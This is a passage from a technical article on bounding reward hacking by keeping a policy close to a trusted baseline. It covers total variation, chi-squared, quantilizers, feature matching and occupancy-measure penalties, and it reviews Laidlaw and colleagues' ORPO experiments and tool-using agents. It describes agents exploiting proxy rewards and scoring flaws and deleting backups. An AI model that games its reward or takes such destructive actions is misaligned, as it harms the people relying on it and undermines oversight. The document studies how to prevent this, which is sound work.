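The true loss can come close to the bound, however, so the horizon factor isn't a defect of the proof. If the baseline never crosses and the new robot crosses with probability 0.0001, the bound is 0.0099 and the true loss is 0.0098.

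Lengthening the horizon soon makes the bound useless. With γ = 0.9, the bound for the two original robots is 0.081 and the loss is 0.074. With γ = 0.999, the true loss is 0.409, but the bound is about 9, even though no loss can exceed 1.

Most algorithms limit KL divergence instead of total variation. Achiam and colleagues convert one into the other with the inequality 2 · TV² ≤ KL. For the crossing robots, a KL of 0.014 means a total variation of at most 0.084, which bounds the loss at 8.3. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 this way would require capping the KL at about 0.000002.

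For long-run averages, where the horizon factor would be infinite, Agnihotri and colleagues replace it with a factor that depends on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. This factor is the largest value of 1/√(1 − λ), where λ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix other than 1. As printed, the resulting bound fails in a simple example where frost kills an intact bed with probability 0.0005 per step and gardeners replant a ruined one with probability 0.01. The long-run share of time with a ruined bed is 13.0% for the baseline and 51.2% for the new robot, a difference of 0.38. Their factor is at most 9.8, which gives a bound of 0.09, below the actual difference. The older bound they set out to tighten uses Kemeny's constant, roughly the expected number of steps to reach a randomly chosen state. That constant is at most about 95 here, which gives a bound of 0.86, and this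 holds. The square root therefore appears to be an error, so the older bound is the one to rely on.

### Chi-squared and the baseline's own variation

Total variation treats all values with the same range alike. We can do better for a value that hardly varies under the baseline. Both occupancy measures add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from V doesn't change the loss. Let the constant be v, the baseline's return on V. Multiplying and dividing each term by the square root of μ_b gives

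loss = Σ [ (μ_b − μ) / √μ_b ] · [ √μ_b · (V − v) ]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the root of the sum of the first factors' squares times the root of the sum of the second factors' squares. The squares of the first factors add up to the chi-squared divergence, and those of the second to the variance of V under the baseline. Hence

loss ≤ σ_b(V) · √χ²(μ‖μ_b)

where σ_b(V) is the standard deviation of V over the states and actions the baseline visits. Achiam and colleagues remark that other choices in Hölder's inequality might lead to useful bounds, and this is one of them, with each pair weighted by the baseline's share. Laidlaw and colleagues rest their case for chi-squared penalties on a related theorem about proxies that correlate with the true reward.

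In the flower bed example, σ_b is √(0.0901 × 0.9099), or 0.286. The chi-squared divergence, calculated from the shares of time the bed is intact and ruined, is 2.02, and its square root is 1.42. The bound is the product of σ_b and this root, 0.407. It equals the true loss because Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality for any variable with only two values. Including whether the robot is crossing raises the divergence to 2.27 and the bound to 0.431. The higher bound is more realistic because a designer who doesn't know about the flowers can't single out the bed.

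V no longer needs a limited range, only a finite standard deviation σ_b under the baseline. A value that can fall by 1,000 is covered if it almost never does so under the baseline. But σ_b is unknown for an omitted value, so the designer can't calculate the bound. The divergence is also infinite if the new policy visits a state-action pair that the baseline never visits, and the bound then places no limit on the loss.

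### Quantilizers and the density ratio

A stricter limit caps the ratio of the two probabilities for every outcome. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in a 2016 workshop paper, are based on this idea. A q-quantilizer ranks the baseline's possible actions by the proxy objective, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the baseline's probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its baseline probability. With q = 1 it copies the baseline, and as q approaches 0 it comes to choose the highest-ranked action that the baseline ever takes.

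The quantilizer discards a fraction 1 − q of the probability and scales up the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let h(a) be the harm from action a, which may be anything as long as it is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ P(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P_b(a) h(a)

where P is the quantilizer's distribution and P_b the baseline's. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) puts it in numbers, a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much as the baseline on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This includes harms that nobody has imagined. Handing the task to an unrestricted optimizer, for example, is an action too, and if the baseline hardly ever takes it, the quantilizer hardly ever will.

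No other method with the same protection scores higher on the proxy. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the baseline does, a harm caused only by that action would break the limit. Every safe distribution must therefore keep each action within that ratio, and the best one gives the actions that score highest on the proxy as much probability as the ratio permits.

Suppose the courtyard robot chooses a whole plan at the start, deciding whether to cross at every step, and the proxy counts crossings. The baseline's plans ruin the bed 9.0% of the time. A 0.5-quantilizer can raise this to at most 18.0%, and it reaches that limit because the higher-scoring half of the plans includes nearly all of those that ruin the bed early enough to matter. For a 0.1-quantilizer, the limit is 90%, but the plans it chooses ruin the bed roughly 60% of the time.

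A cap on the ratio also limits the other divergences. If no outcome is more than twice as likely as under the baseline, total variation is at most 0.5, KL at most log 2 and chi-squared at most 1. The reverse is not true, and the difference is greatest for rare harms. Take a harm that is present 0.01% of the time under the baseline:

| Limit on the occupancy measure | Largest share of time with the harm |
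|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.5 | 50% |
| KL at most 0.693 (log 2) | 11.4% |
| Chi-squared at most 1 | 1.0% |
| Ratio at most 2 | 0.02% |

### What happens when the cap applies at every step

The guarantee covers one choice, and if the agent quantilizes again at each step, the ratios multiply. Suppose the courtyard gate has a keypad with two buttons, which the baseline robot presses at random as it passes. If a particular sequence of 20 presses opens the gate, the baseline has about a one in a million chance of entering it in any given 20 presses. A robot that applies a 0.5-quantilizer to each press always presses the button the proxy favors, so if the proxy happens to favor the right button each time, the robot enters the code with certainty. Doubling the probability of each correct press therefore makes the harm about a million times as likely over 20 presses.

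The crossing robot shows the same effect on a small scale. A 0.1-quantilizer applied at each step produces exactly this robot if it ranks crossing first, because the crossing probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01. The share of time with a ruined bed rises only 5.5-fold, which is within the factor of 10. But suppose crossing bare soil damages a pipe underneath. Such crossings take up 0.009% of the baseline's time and 0.50% of the new robot's, 55 times as much, because the new robot crosses more often and finds the soil bare more often.

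One remedy is to divide the permitted factor among the steps. A total factor of 10 over 100 steps allows a factor of 1.023 per step. The other is to cap the ratio between occupancy measures, so that μ(s, a) ≤ μ_b(s, a)/q for every state-action pair. This adds one linear condition per pair to the linear program for constrained decision processes, and it covers every harm that is a function of states and actions. If the ratio is capped at 2, the courtyard robot could cross an intact bed with a probability of about 0.0022, and the bed would be ruined 18.0% of the time.

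### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

Harm must not be negative, which is a more restrictive condition than it looks. Suppose half of the baseline's actions improve an omitted value by 100 and the other half reduce it by 100. The baseline's average effect is zero, which seems acceptable. But if the proxy favors the harmful half, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses only from that half and reduces the value by 100 on average.

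Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out how much this costs. If the omitted value never exceeds c, and its average under the baseline is at least −k, its average under the quantilizer is at least

−k/q − (1 − q)c/q

In the example, k is 0, c is 100 and q is 0.5, so the formula gives −100. Without an upper limit c, there is no guarantee, and only copying the baseline is safe. If the omitted value has a lower limit instead, Carey proves that either pure copying or pure optimization offers a better guarantee than anything in between.

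Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with a misleading proxy, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. In one, a simulated one-legged robot should hop forward, but its proxy rewards leaning forward. In all three games, agents trained on the proxy alone exploited it and got a lower true score than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two games. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only one of the three that met the conditions of the theorem. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to an exact quantilizer, because Carey's were neural networks that imitated the best demonstrations, but it does make the evidence for quantilizers in practice weaker than the proof.

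### Matching a list of features

All the bounds so far compare whole distributions, so they penalize harmless novelty. A designer who can list what might matter, but not how much each item matters, can compare only those items. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as an example. People trade off speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane, and they can drive well without being able to state how much weight they give each one.

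Let φ₁ to φ_k be the listed features, each between 0 and 1, and suppose the true value is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights w whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Let fᵢ(π) be the average of feature i under the occupancy measure of π. Then J(π, V) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(π), and

loss ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖f(π_b) − f(π)‖ ≤ ‖f(π_b) − f(π)‖

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. A policy whose feature averages lie within ε of the baseline's therefore loses at most ε, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng call the baseline the expert, and their algorithm finds such a policy as follows:

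1. Start with any policy and compute its feature averages.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.
4. At the end, choose one of the policies at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the averages as close as possible to the expert's.

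The algorithm can succeed without finding the expert's real weights, but it needs enough demonstrations to estimate the averages. By the paper's formula, about 11,500 recorded runs are enough to give a 95% chance of keeping the error in normalized return within 0.05 when there are three features.

The protection depends on which features are on the list. If no weighted sum of them reproduces some part of V, that part can add to the loss, by an amount at most proportional to its size. Abbeel and Ng call this graceful degradation. The bound is reassuring when the missing part is small, but for an omitted value the missing part can be all of V. On a list that contains only the bed, the courtyard robot that respected the cap on bed damage matches the baseline perfectly, even though it tracked 91 times as much mud indoors.

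Matching also prevents the robot from doing better than the baseline on the flowers. If the designer knows which direction is good for each feature, a one-sided condition like that of Satija and colleagues is enough. With exact estimates, it ensures that the robot does no worse than the baseline under any non-negative weights.

### Freezing a variable

A frozen variable keeps its starting value at every step. Write k for the frozen variables, k₀ for their starting values and g(k) for an omitted value that depends on nothing else. Then g equals g(k₀) at every step of every run, and

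J(π, g) = g(k₀)

for every policy that respects the freeze. The loss, measured from the starting state, is zero. The discount, the length of the run and the strength of the optimization don't appear, so a far more capable optimizer gets no further than a weak one. Unlike feature matching, the result doesn't require g to be a weighted sum. It holds for any function of the frozen variables, including one that reacts violently to small changes. As in the proof for frozen attributes, it depends on the freeze being enforceable.

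If the freeze fails a fraction η of the time, the loss is at most η times the range of g. A sensor that misses some damage to the bed therefore weakens the guarantee only in proportion to η.

As with the robot parked in the doorway, a value that also depends on a free variable gets no such promise.

### The bounds on the flower bed

The table applies the bounds to the first robot and to the robot that uses only the east corridor and never touches the bed.

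| Calculation | Crossing robot | East-corridor robot |
|---|---|---|
| True loss on the flowers | 0.407 | −0.090 (a gain) |
| Total variation, bed and route recorded | 0.412 | 1 |
| Total variation, bed only | 0.407 | 0.090 |
| Average action difference times 99 | 0.891 | 99 |
| Chi-squared bound, bed and route recorded | 0.431 | infinite |
| Chi-squared bound, bed only | 0.407 | 0.090 |
| Freeze on the bed | forbids this robot | 0 |

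The harmless robot scores as more dangerous than the harmful one in every comparison that includes the route. Restricting the comparison to the bed corrects the ranking, but a designer can do that only after listing the bed.

### What the designer has to know

The next table gives the general results. The first four limits need a baseline but no list of what matters, and the last two need a list.

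| Limit | Omitted values it covers | Largest loss | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation between occupancy measures at most τ | Any function of recorded states and actions with range 1 | τ | The state description includes what matters |
| Average action difference at most α | Any function of recorded states with range 1 | αγ/(1 − γ) | The same |
| Chi-squared between occupancy measures at most κ | Any function of recorded states and actions | σ_b√κ | The value varies little under the baseline |
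| Probability ratio at most 1/q | Any harm that is never negative | Harm rises to at most 1/q times the baseline's | The baseline does little harm, and the cap covers the whole run |
| Listed features matched to within ε | Weighted sums of those features | ε | The list is complete |
| Variables frozen | Any function of those variables alone | 0 | The freeze is enforceable and nothing else moves them |

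A behavior limit tight enough to protect every omitted value also leaves little room to improve the proxy objective, which the loss column doesn't show. The proxy is itself a function of states and actions, so a bound that holds for every such function holds for the proxy too. If total variation is at most 0.01, no omitted value with range 1 can fall by more than 0.01, but a proxy with range 1 can't rise by more than 0.01 either. To give the same guarantee in the courtyard, a limit on actions must keep the average difference to about 0.0001, so the robot could depart from the baseline about once in 10,000 steps. Chi-squared relaxes this restriction somewhat, because the proxy can gain more than an omitted value loses if the proxy varies more under the baseline.

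Freezing the flower bed doesn't have this symmetry, because the robot can still change its whole route, and the proxy can rise by its full range while the flowers lose nothing. But a freeze requires more knowledge from the designer, since someone has to put the bed on the list or at least record its condition and lock it by default.

People may not be able to supply all the knowledge required. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer who sends an agent a message about what people value, from which the agent forms a fixed objective that scores outcomes. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent produces a catastrophe unless the message contains an impractically large number of bits. A catastrophe here means doing far worse than a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of people's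 values. A penalty on listed variables is part of such an objective, so adding a few more penalties won't prevent catastrophe where these conditions hold. The theorem doesn't directly address hard bans, which also need a list but don't need weights.

A baseline carries information about what people value without anyone having to list it. In one of their examples, an agent maintains the software of an energy grid. If it does nothing, the utility keeps whatever value the grid has under its present human managers. This is the best argument for behavior limits, but its strength depends on how good the baseline is. All the bounds except the one for a freeze compare the new policy with the baseline, so they leave out the baseline's own damage. If the courtyard's owners look further ahead and set γ to 0.9999, the baseline robot leaves them with a ruined bed 91% of the time, yet a robot that copies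 it perfectly has a loss of zero.

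## Is it safer to compare the states a policy visits than the actions it takes?

The chi-squared bound in the previous section covers an omitted value that the designer knows nothing about. Designers usually know a little more, because they choose a proxy that correlates with what they want in the situations they have in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues assume this correlation and derive a guarantee for penalties on occupancy measures. They also prove that the same guarantee doesn't hold for a large class of penalties on action probabilities.

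### Correlated proxies

Let R be the true reward, which includes everything people care about, and R̃ the proxy. Subtract from each its return under the baseline, and divide by its standard deviation over the state-action pairs the baseline visits. Call the results Z and Z̃. R̃ is an r-correlated proxy if

r = Σ μ_b(s, a) Z̃(s, a) Z(s, a)

is greater than zero. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, weighted by how often the baseline visits each pair. The definition of reward hacking in the first section applies to proxies of this kind, and a proxy is "hackable" if some optimal policy for it has a lower true return than the baseline.

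The correlation requirement excludes cases that nobody would call hacking. An agent that maximizes −R will lower the true return, but −R is not a plausible proxy. Earlier definitions tended to be too strict. For example, Skalse and colleagues found in 2022 that their "unhackable" proxies had to be rescaled copies of the true reward.

Learned reward models also fit the definition. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the baseline's data is at most ε times the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. An error of 10% of the variance therefore gives a correlation of at least 0.9, but only on behavior like the baseline's.

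### The guarantee for occupancy measures

Theorem 5.1 bounds the change in true return, measured in standard deviations:

( J(π, R) − J(π_b, R) ) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ ( J(π, R̃) − J(π_b, R̃) ) / σ_R̃ − √( (1 − r²) · χ²(μ‖μ_b) ) ]

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the previous section to the difference D = Z̃ − rZ. Under the baseline, D has mean zero and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r², so its average can rise by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ² when the agent moves from the baseline's occupancy measure to the new one. That rise equals the standardized proxy gain minus r times the standardized true gain, and rearranging gives the theorem.

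This suggests giving the optimizer the objective

J(π, R̃) − λ √χ²(μ‖μ_b), with λ = σ_R̃ √(1 − r²)

If a policy scores higher than the baseline on this penalized objective, its true return is higher too. The penalty weight λ is smaller when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward. In units of σ_R̃, λ is 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.44 for 0.9 and 0.14 for 0.99.

The theorem's most important condition, carried over from the earlier chi-squared bound, is that the new policy visits only state-action pairs that the baseline also visits. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the east-corridor robot, even though that robot is harmless. The designer also needs a lower limit on r, and estimating one requires some observations of the true reward. The theorem also uses the actual divergence between the occupancy measures, which a training algorithm can only estimate.

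Even when these conditions hold, the bound may not be above zero for any policy. The same Cauchy–Schwarz argument shows that the standardized proxy gain can't exceed √χ². The bound is above zero only if the policy achieves more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum, which is 87% when r is 0.5. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards without going anywhere the baseline doesn't, yet no policy has a bound above zero. For every such r, they also construct an environment in which maximizing the bound produces the best policy for the true reward. They have no general rule for predicting which case applies.

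The guarantee covers the true reward as a whole, not each value within it. Suppose the courtyard proxy counts crossings of the flower bed, and the owners value one crossing as much as 5.2 steps with an intact bed. The proxy is uncorrelated with the flowers under the baseline, but its correlation with everything the owners want is 0.5. Raising the crossing probability from 0.001 to 0.01 gains 0.009 on the proxy but adds a penalty of 0.041, so it lowers the optimizer's objective. If a crossing were worth 60 steps with an intact bed, the correlation would be 0.99 and the penalty for the same increase would be only 0.007. The robot could then ruin the bed half the time and still gain more on the proxy than it lost to the penalty. The owners would be better off overall by their own valuation, but the guarantee would not protect the flowers.

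### Why an average over actions can't give the same guarantee

Theorem A.5 covers penalties based on the divergence between action distributions. The divergence can be total variation, KL, chi-squared or any similar measure, averaged over the states the new policy visits. The penalty can be any strictly increasing function of that average that is zero at zero. For every such penalty and any correlation r, there is an environment in which some policy's proxy gain exceeds its penalty while its true return falls below the baseline's.

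The proof uses an environment with four states. With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, it looks like this:

| State | Probability of starting there | True reward | Proxy reward | Baseline's share of time | New policy's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | +1 | +1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.375 | −1 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.24875 | +1 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| D | 0.00125 | −1 | +1 | 0.125 | 0.167 |

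An agent that starts in A, B or D stays there. In C it can stay or move permanently to D, and the baseline moves with probability 0.01 at each step. The baseline therefore spends 0.01 × 0.24875 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.125 of its time in C. The two rewards agree for 75% of the baseline's time and disagree for the other 25%. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

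The new policy moves from C to D with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01. Its share of time in C is 0.01 × 0.24875 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or 0.083, and the rest goes to D. The proxy return rises from 0 to 0.083 and the true return falls from 0 to −0.083.

The KL divergence between the action probabilities in C is 0.98 · log(0.98/0.99) + 0.02 · log 2 = 0.0039. The policies differ only in C, where the agent spends 8.3% of its time, so the average divergence is about 0.0003. The occupancy measures differ much more, because the extra moves accumulate in D.

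| Penalty | Size | Proxy gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL between actions, weight 1 | 0.0003 | +0.083 |
| Root of average chi-squared between actions, weight 0.87 | 0.025 | +0.058 |
| Root of chi-squared between state-action occupancies, weight 0.87 | 0.145 | −0.062 |
| Root of chi-squared between state occupancies, weight 0.87 | 0.144 | −0.061 |

The harmful change remains profitable under both action penalties but not under either occupancy penalty. The second and third rows use the same divergence, square root and weight, so the third row's advantage comes entirely from comparing occupancies rather than actions.

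A KL penalty could also prevent the change, but its weight would have to exceed about 254. For any fixed penalty, the theorem gives an environment where that penalty fails. With γ = 0.9999 and a baseline that moves with probability 0.0001, for example, doubling that probability changes both returns by the same 0.083, but the weight would have to exceed about 26,000. The theorem doesn't rule out using a heavy enough action penalty in a single environment with a known horizon.

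It also applies only to averages per step. If the designer penalizes the discounted total of the KL divergences over a run, the penalty for doubling the probability is 0.033 in the first environment and 0.032 in the one with the longer horizon, so it doesn't fade as runs get longer. The total is never smaller than the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, which is 0.014 in the first environment. This is because, if each run ends at random with probability 1 − γ per step, the occupancy measure describes only the run's last step, and discarding the other steps can't increase KL. A penalty on the total is therefore at least as strict as an occupancy KL penalty of the same weight, but it also penalizes every harmless change of route.

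Theorem 5.1 itself is somewhat pessimistic. For the four-state example it allows a true loss of up to 0.12, although the actual loss is 0.083. Liu and colleagues prove a sharper bound. If g is the standardized proxy gain, the standardized true change is at least

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

The bound comes from finding the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. Any such reward has a part that follows the proxy and an uncorrelated remainder, and only the remainder can penalize the agent. With state occupancies, the bound is exactly −0.083 for the example. No additional policies qualify under it, however, because both bounds are positive under the same condition, g > √(1 − r²) · √χ².

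### Training with a discriminator

A neural-network policy outputs its action probabilities directly, but nobody can read an occupancy measure off it in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two measures with a second network, the discriminator. Their algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

1. Collect runs of the current policy and of the baseline.
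2. Train the discriminator to tell which of the two produced a given state-action pair.
3. Estimate chi-squared as the average of e^d − 1 over the current policy's pairs, where d is the discriminator's output.
4. Replace the reward for each pair with R̃ − (λ/√χ²)(e^d − 1).
5. Update the policy on the adjusted reward, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Step 2 yields the ratio because the best possible discriminator outputs the logarithm of the odds. If a pair occurs three times as often under the current policy as under the baseline, the odds are 3 to 1 and d is log 3.

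In the four-state example, suppose the current policy moves with probability 0.02 and the discriminator takes only states as input. The ratio μ/μ_b is 1.33 in D and 0.67 in C, and λ/√χ² is 5.21. The adjustment lowers the reward for D from +1 to 1 − 5.21 × 0.33 = −0.73 and raises the reward for C from −1 to +0.73. The next update therefore makes the policy stay in C more often.

Because e^d can get very large, Laidlaw and colleagues limit the size of the adjustment and discard the most extreme 1% at each end when estimating chi-squared. In the glucose task described below, the discriminator's output closely matched the exact ratio for one trained policy. But Liu and colleagues later found that the original training schedule gave the discriminator too few updates.

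### Results in five environments

The experiments cover the traffic simulation from the first section and four other tasks:

- In pandemic mitigation, the agent sets the level of lockdown restrictions, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In glucose control, it doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
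- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where every tomato looks watered.
- In language-model training, a reward model with 70 million parameters serves as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose ordinary policies as baselines. For traffic, they trained a network to imitate a standard model of human driving. The glucose baseline imitated a conventional insulin controller, and the pandemic baseline imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used. The tomato baseline was a good policy that acted at random 10% of the time. In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the baseline, but optimizing the proxy without restraint pushed the true return well below the baseline's.

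The table gives the median true return over five random seeds for the four environments where the comparisons differ. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
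| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| State occupancy chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The difference is clearest in glucose control. Both action penalties prevented the disaster that occurred without a penalty, but left the patient slightly worse off than the baseline did. The state-action chi-squared penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the baseline and a policy trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this with the example of a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step. Its actions look almost normal, but the shortfall accumulates and carries the patient's glucose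 far outside the healthy range, which a comparison of visited states can detect.

In traffic, the action penalties closed about 70% of the gap, and the choice of occupancy measure mattered more than the choice between actions and occupancies. The chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, barely better than the baseline and clearly worse than either action penalty. One possible reason is that the traffic rewards, as Liu and colleagues describe them, include acceleration, which the agent controls through its actions. The state-only version of Theorem 5.1 requires rewards that don't depend on actions. The order reversed in the pandemic task, where the state-only penalties beat the state-action ones. Even the best of them, though it avoided reward hacking, closed only about a fifth of the gap.

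In the tomato gridworld, two penalized agents beat the one trained on the true reward, which can't have been close to optimal.

### How much depends on the weight

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty weights in the table by comparing true returns, much as Krakovna and colleagues used a hidden measure in their reachability experiments. (In the tomato task, the KL penalties on state and state-action occupancies did better at another weight, with returns of 7.62 and 7.32.) A designer without access to the true reward can't choose this way, as Liu and colleagues also object, so it matters how many weights would have worked. Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven weights for each chi-squared penalty in each of the four environments, or 28 combinations per penalty. The state-action occupancy penalty beat the baseline in 17 of them and the action penalty in 7. In the pandemic and glucose tasks,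 the action penalty didn't beat the baseline at any weight.

The theorem prescribes a weight, but the best results came from smaller ones. In traffic, glucose and tomatoes, the best state-action weight was 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation, which is the theoretical value for a correlation of 0.98. A designer unsure of the correlation would choose a higher weight, up to 1.0 times the standard deviation for a proxy that is barely correlated at all. The results at that weight look quite different:

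| Environment | Baseline | Action chi-squared | State-action occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.70 | −1.85 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.39 | −12.20 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −113.3 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.14 | 7.99 |

The glucose result is the most troubling, because the trained policy did much worse than the baseline. With an exact penalty and a perfect optimizer, this weight should keep the true return at or above the baseline's for any correlated proxy, since copying the baseline is always an option. The theorem is sound, so either the estimated ratios were wrong or training failed to find a policy that scored as well as the baseline on the penalized objective. The guarantee applies to the exact objective, and these runs show that it doesn't always hold for ORPO. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation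 in RL* (2026) adds that, in many of its gridworld runs, no weight ranks the truly better policy first.

### Why the comparisons coincide for chatbots

In the usual way of training a chatbot, the model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets a reward. The state is the prompt, which comes from a dataset the model can't influence. The occupancy of a prompt-response pair is then the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response. In the ratio between two models the prompt's probability cancels, leaving

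μ(s, a) / μ_b(s, a) = π(a|s) / π_b(a|s)

Total variation, KL and chi-squared depend only on this ratio and the baseline's probabilities. By Lemma A.6, each therefore has the same value for occupancy measures as for responses, averaged over prompts. In this setting, the KL penalty that developers already use is an occupancy penalty, so they don't need a discriminator.

One can also treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action, with the text so far as the state. Lemma A.7 shows that the equivalence survives for KL. Each text has only one history, because the model can reach it only by writing exactly those tokens in that order. The occupancy ratio for a text is thus the product of the ratios for its tokens, and its logarithm is a sum. Adding up the terms gives

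KL(μ‖μ_b) = discounted total of KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_b(·|sₜ) ) along the new policy's runs

The right side is the total over a run, which Theorem A.5 doesn't cover, and not the average per step, which it does.

For chatbots, the remaining choice is which divergence to use, and chi-squared did slightly better than KL on a typical run and much better on the worst one. With its best weight, the chi-squared penalty reached a median true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL and 16.37 for the original model. Of the nine weights tested for each penalty, chi-squared beat the original model at five, while KL beat it at two. Laidlaw and colleagues also had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini compare the trained models' answers with the original's. The chi-squared models won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in all five training runs. The KL models won a median of 51.5%, but one run exploited the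 proxy and won only 12%.

### Where they should part for agents that use tools

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to diverge once developers train language models over many turns or with tools. In that setting, tools return results that the model doesn't determine, and different sequences of actions can lead to the same result.

If the state is the full transcript, including everything the tools returned, KL between occupancy measures equals the total KL between actions. Lemma A.7 formally assumes a deterministic environment, but the equality also holds when tool results are unpredictable. Each state still has only one history, and the tools respond to a given command with the same probabilities whichever policy issued it, so those probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi,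 Yuan and colleagues, 2024) relies on this cancellation.

Comparing states gives a different result from comparing actions when the state describes the world the agent acts on but not how the agent changed it. Suppose an agent has to move a file into an archive. The baseline uses a standard command 99% of the time and a script 1% of the time, and a new policy reverses these shares. The KL divergence between their actions is 4.5, but the file ends up in the same place, so the KL divergence between the resulting file states is zero.

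A rare destructive action shows the opposite pattern. If the baseline permanently deletes a backup with probability 0.0001 per step and the new policy does so with probability 0.001, the average KL between actions is only 0.0014, but with γ = 0.99 the share of time without a backup rises from 1% to 9%. An occupancy comparison detects this change if it records the backup, but one that records only transcripts is just another way of adding up differences in actions. For tool-using agents, the case for occupancy measures therefore depends on recording files, databases and other external states, as benchmarks such as Agent-Diff already do.

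Shi and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment, but their state is the transcript rather than such a record. They train agents on pairs of better and worse runs, limiting occupancy divergence instead of the usual action divergence. With the transcript as the state, the occupancy ratios reduce to action ratios, and in practice the change gives early steps more weight than late ones. In a run of ten steps with γ = 0.9, the first step has a weight of 1 and the last about 0.06.

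They compared this method with direct preference optimization, the standard method for learning from such pairs, on an online shop, school science experiments and household tasks described in text. When the worse runs contained repeated actions and meaningless text, their method raised the average task reward in eight of ten comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered it in the other two, by 0.003 and 0.041. The method also corrects for differences in the length of runs, so the gains can't all be credited to the occupancy limit. More importantly, the agents were trained and tested on the task's own score, and the experiment didn't measure any values missing from that score.

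Other work on multi-turn training mostly keeps the action penalty. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) applies a KL penalty relative to a reference model for an agent that receives outside observations. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses the decomposition of the KL divergence between whole conversations into KL divergences at individual states.

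No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly compare action and occupancy penalties on tool-using agents. Some recent papers use occupancy or visited states for other purposes. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) bounds how far an update shifts the distribution of partly written outputs within a single turn, which helps control the update's error. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalizes agents for receiving the same observation again. In one household task, the agent trained without this penalty failed after 50 steps, 31 of which had no effect, while the agent trained with it finished in eight. The penalty is meant to encourage exploration and doesn't keep the agent near a baseline.

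*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) is a more suitable setting for the missing comparison, because its agents use tools over several steps and can exploit flaws in how their work is scored. It evaluates one defense, which is hardening the environment against such exploits. An occupancy penalty there would also need a discriminator that can compare the contents of file systems or databases. The discriminators in ORPO's experiments were small networks, with two layers of 256 units, that took simulator states and actions as input.

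## When does staying close to trusted behavior fail to protect omitted values?

A behavior limit can hold exactly as designed and still do little to protect the values that the proxy leaves out. This can happen when the proxy occasionally overrates an output by an enormous amount.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

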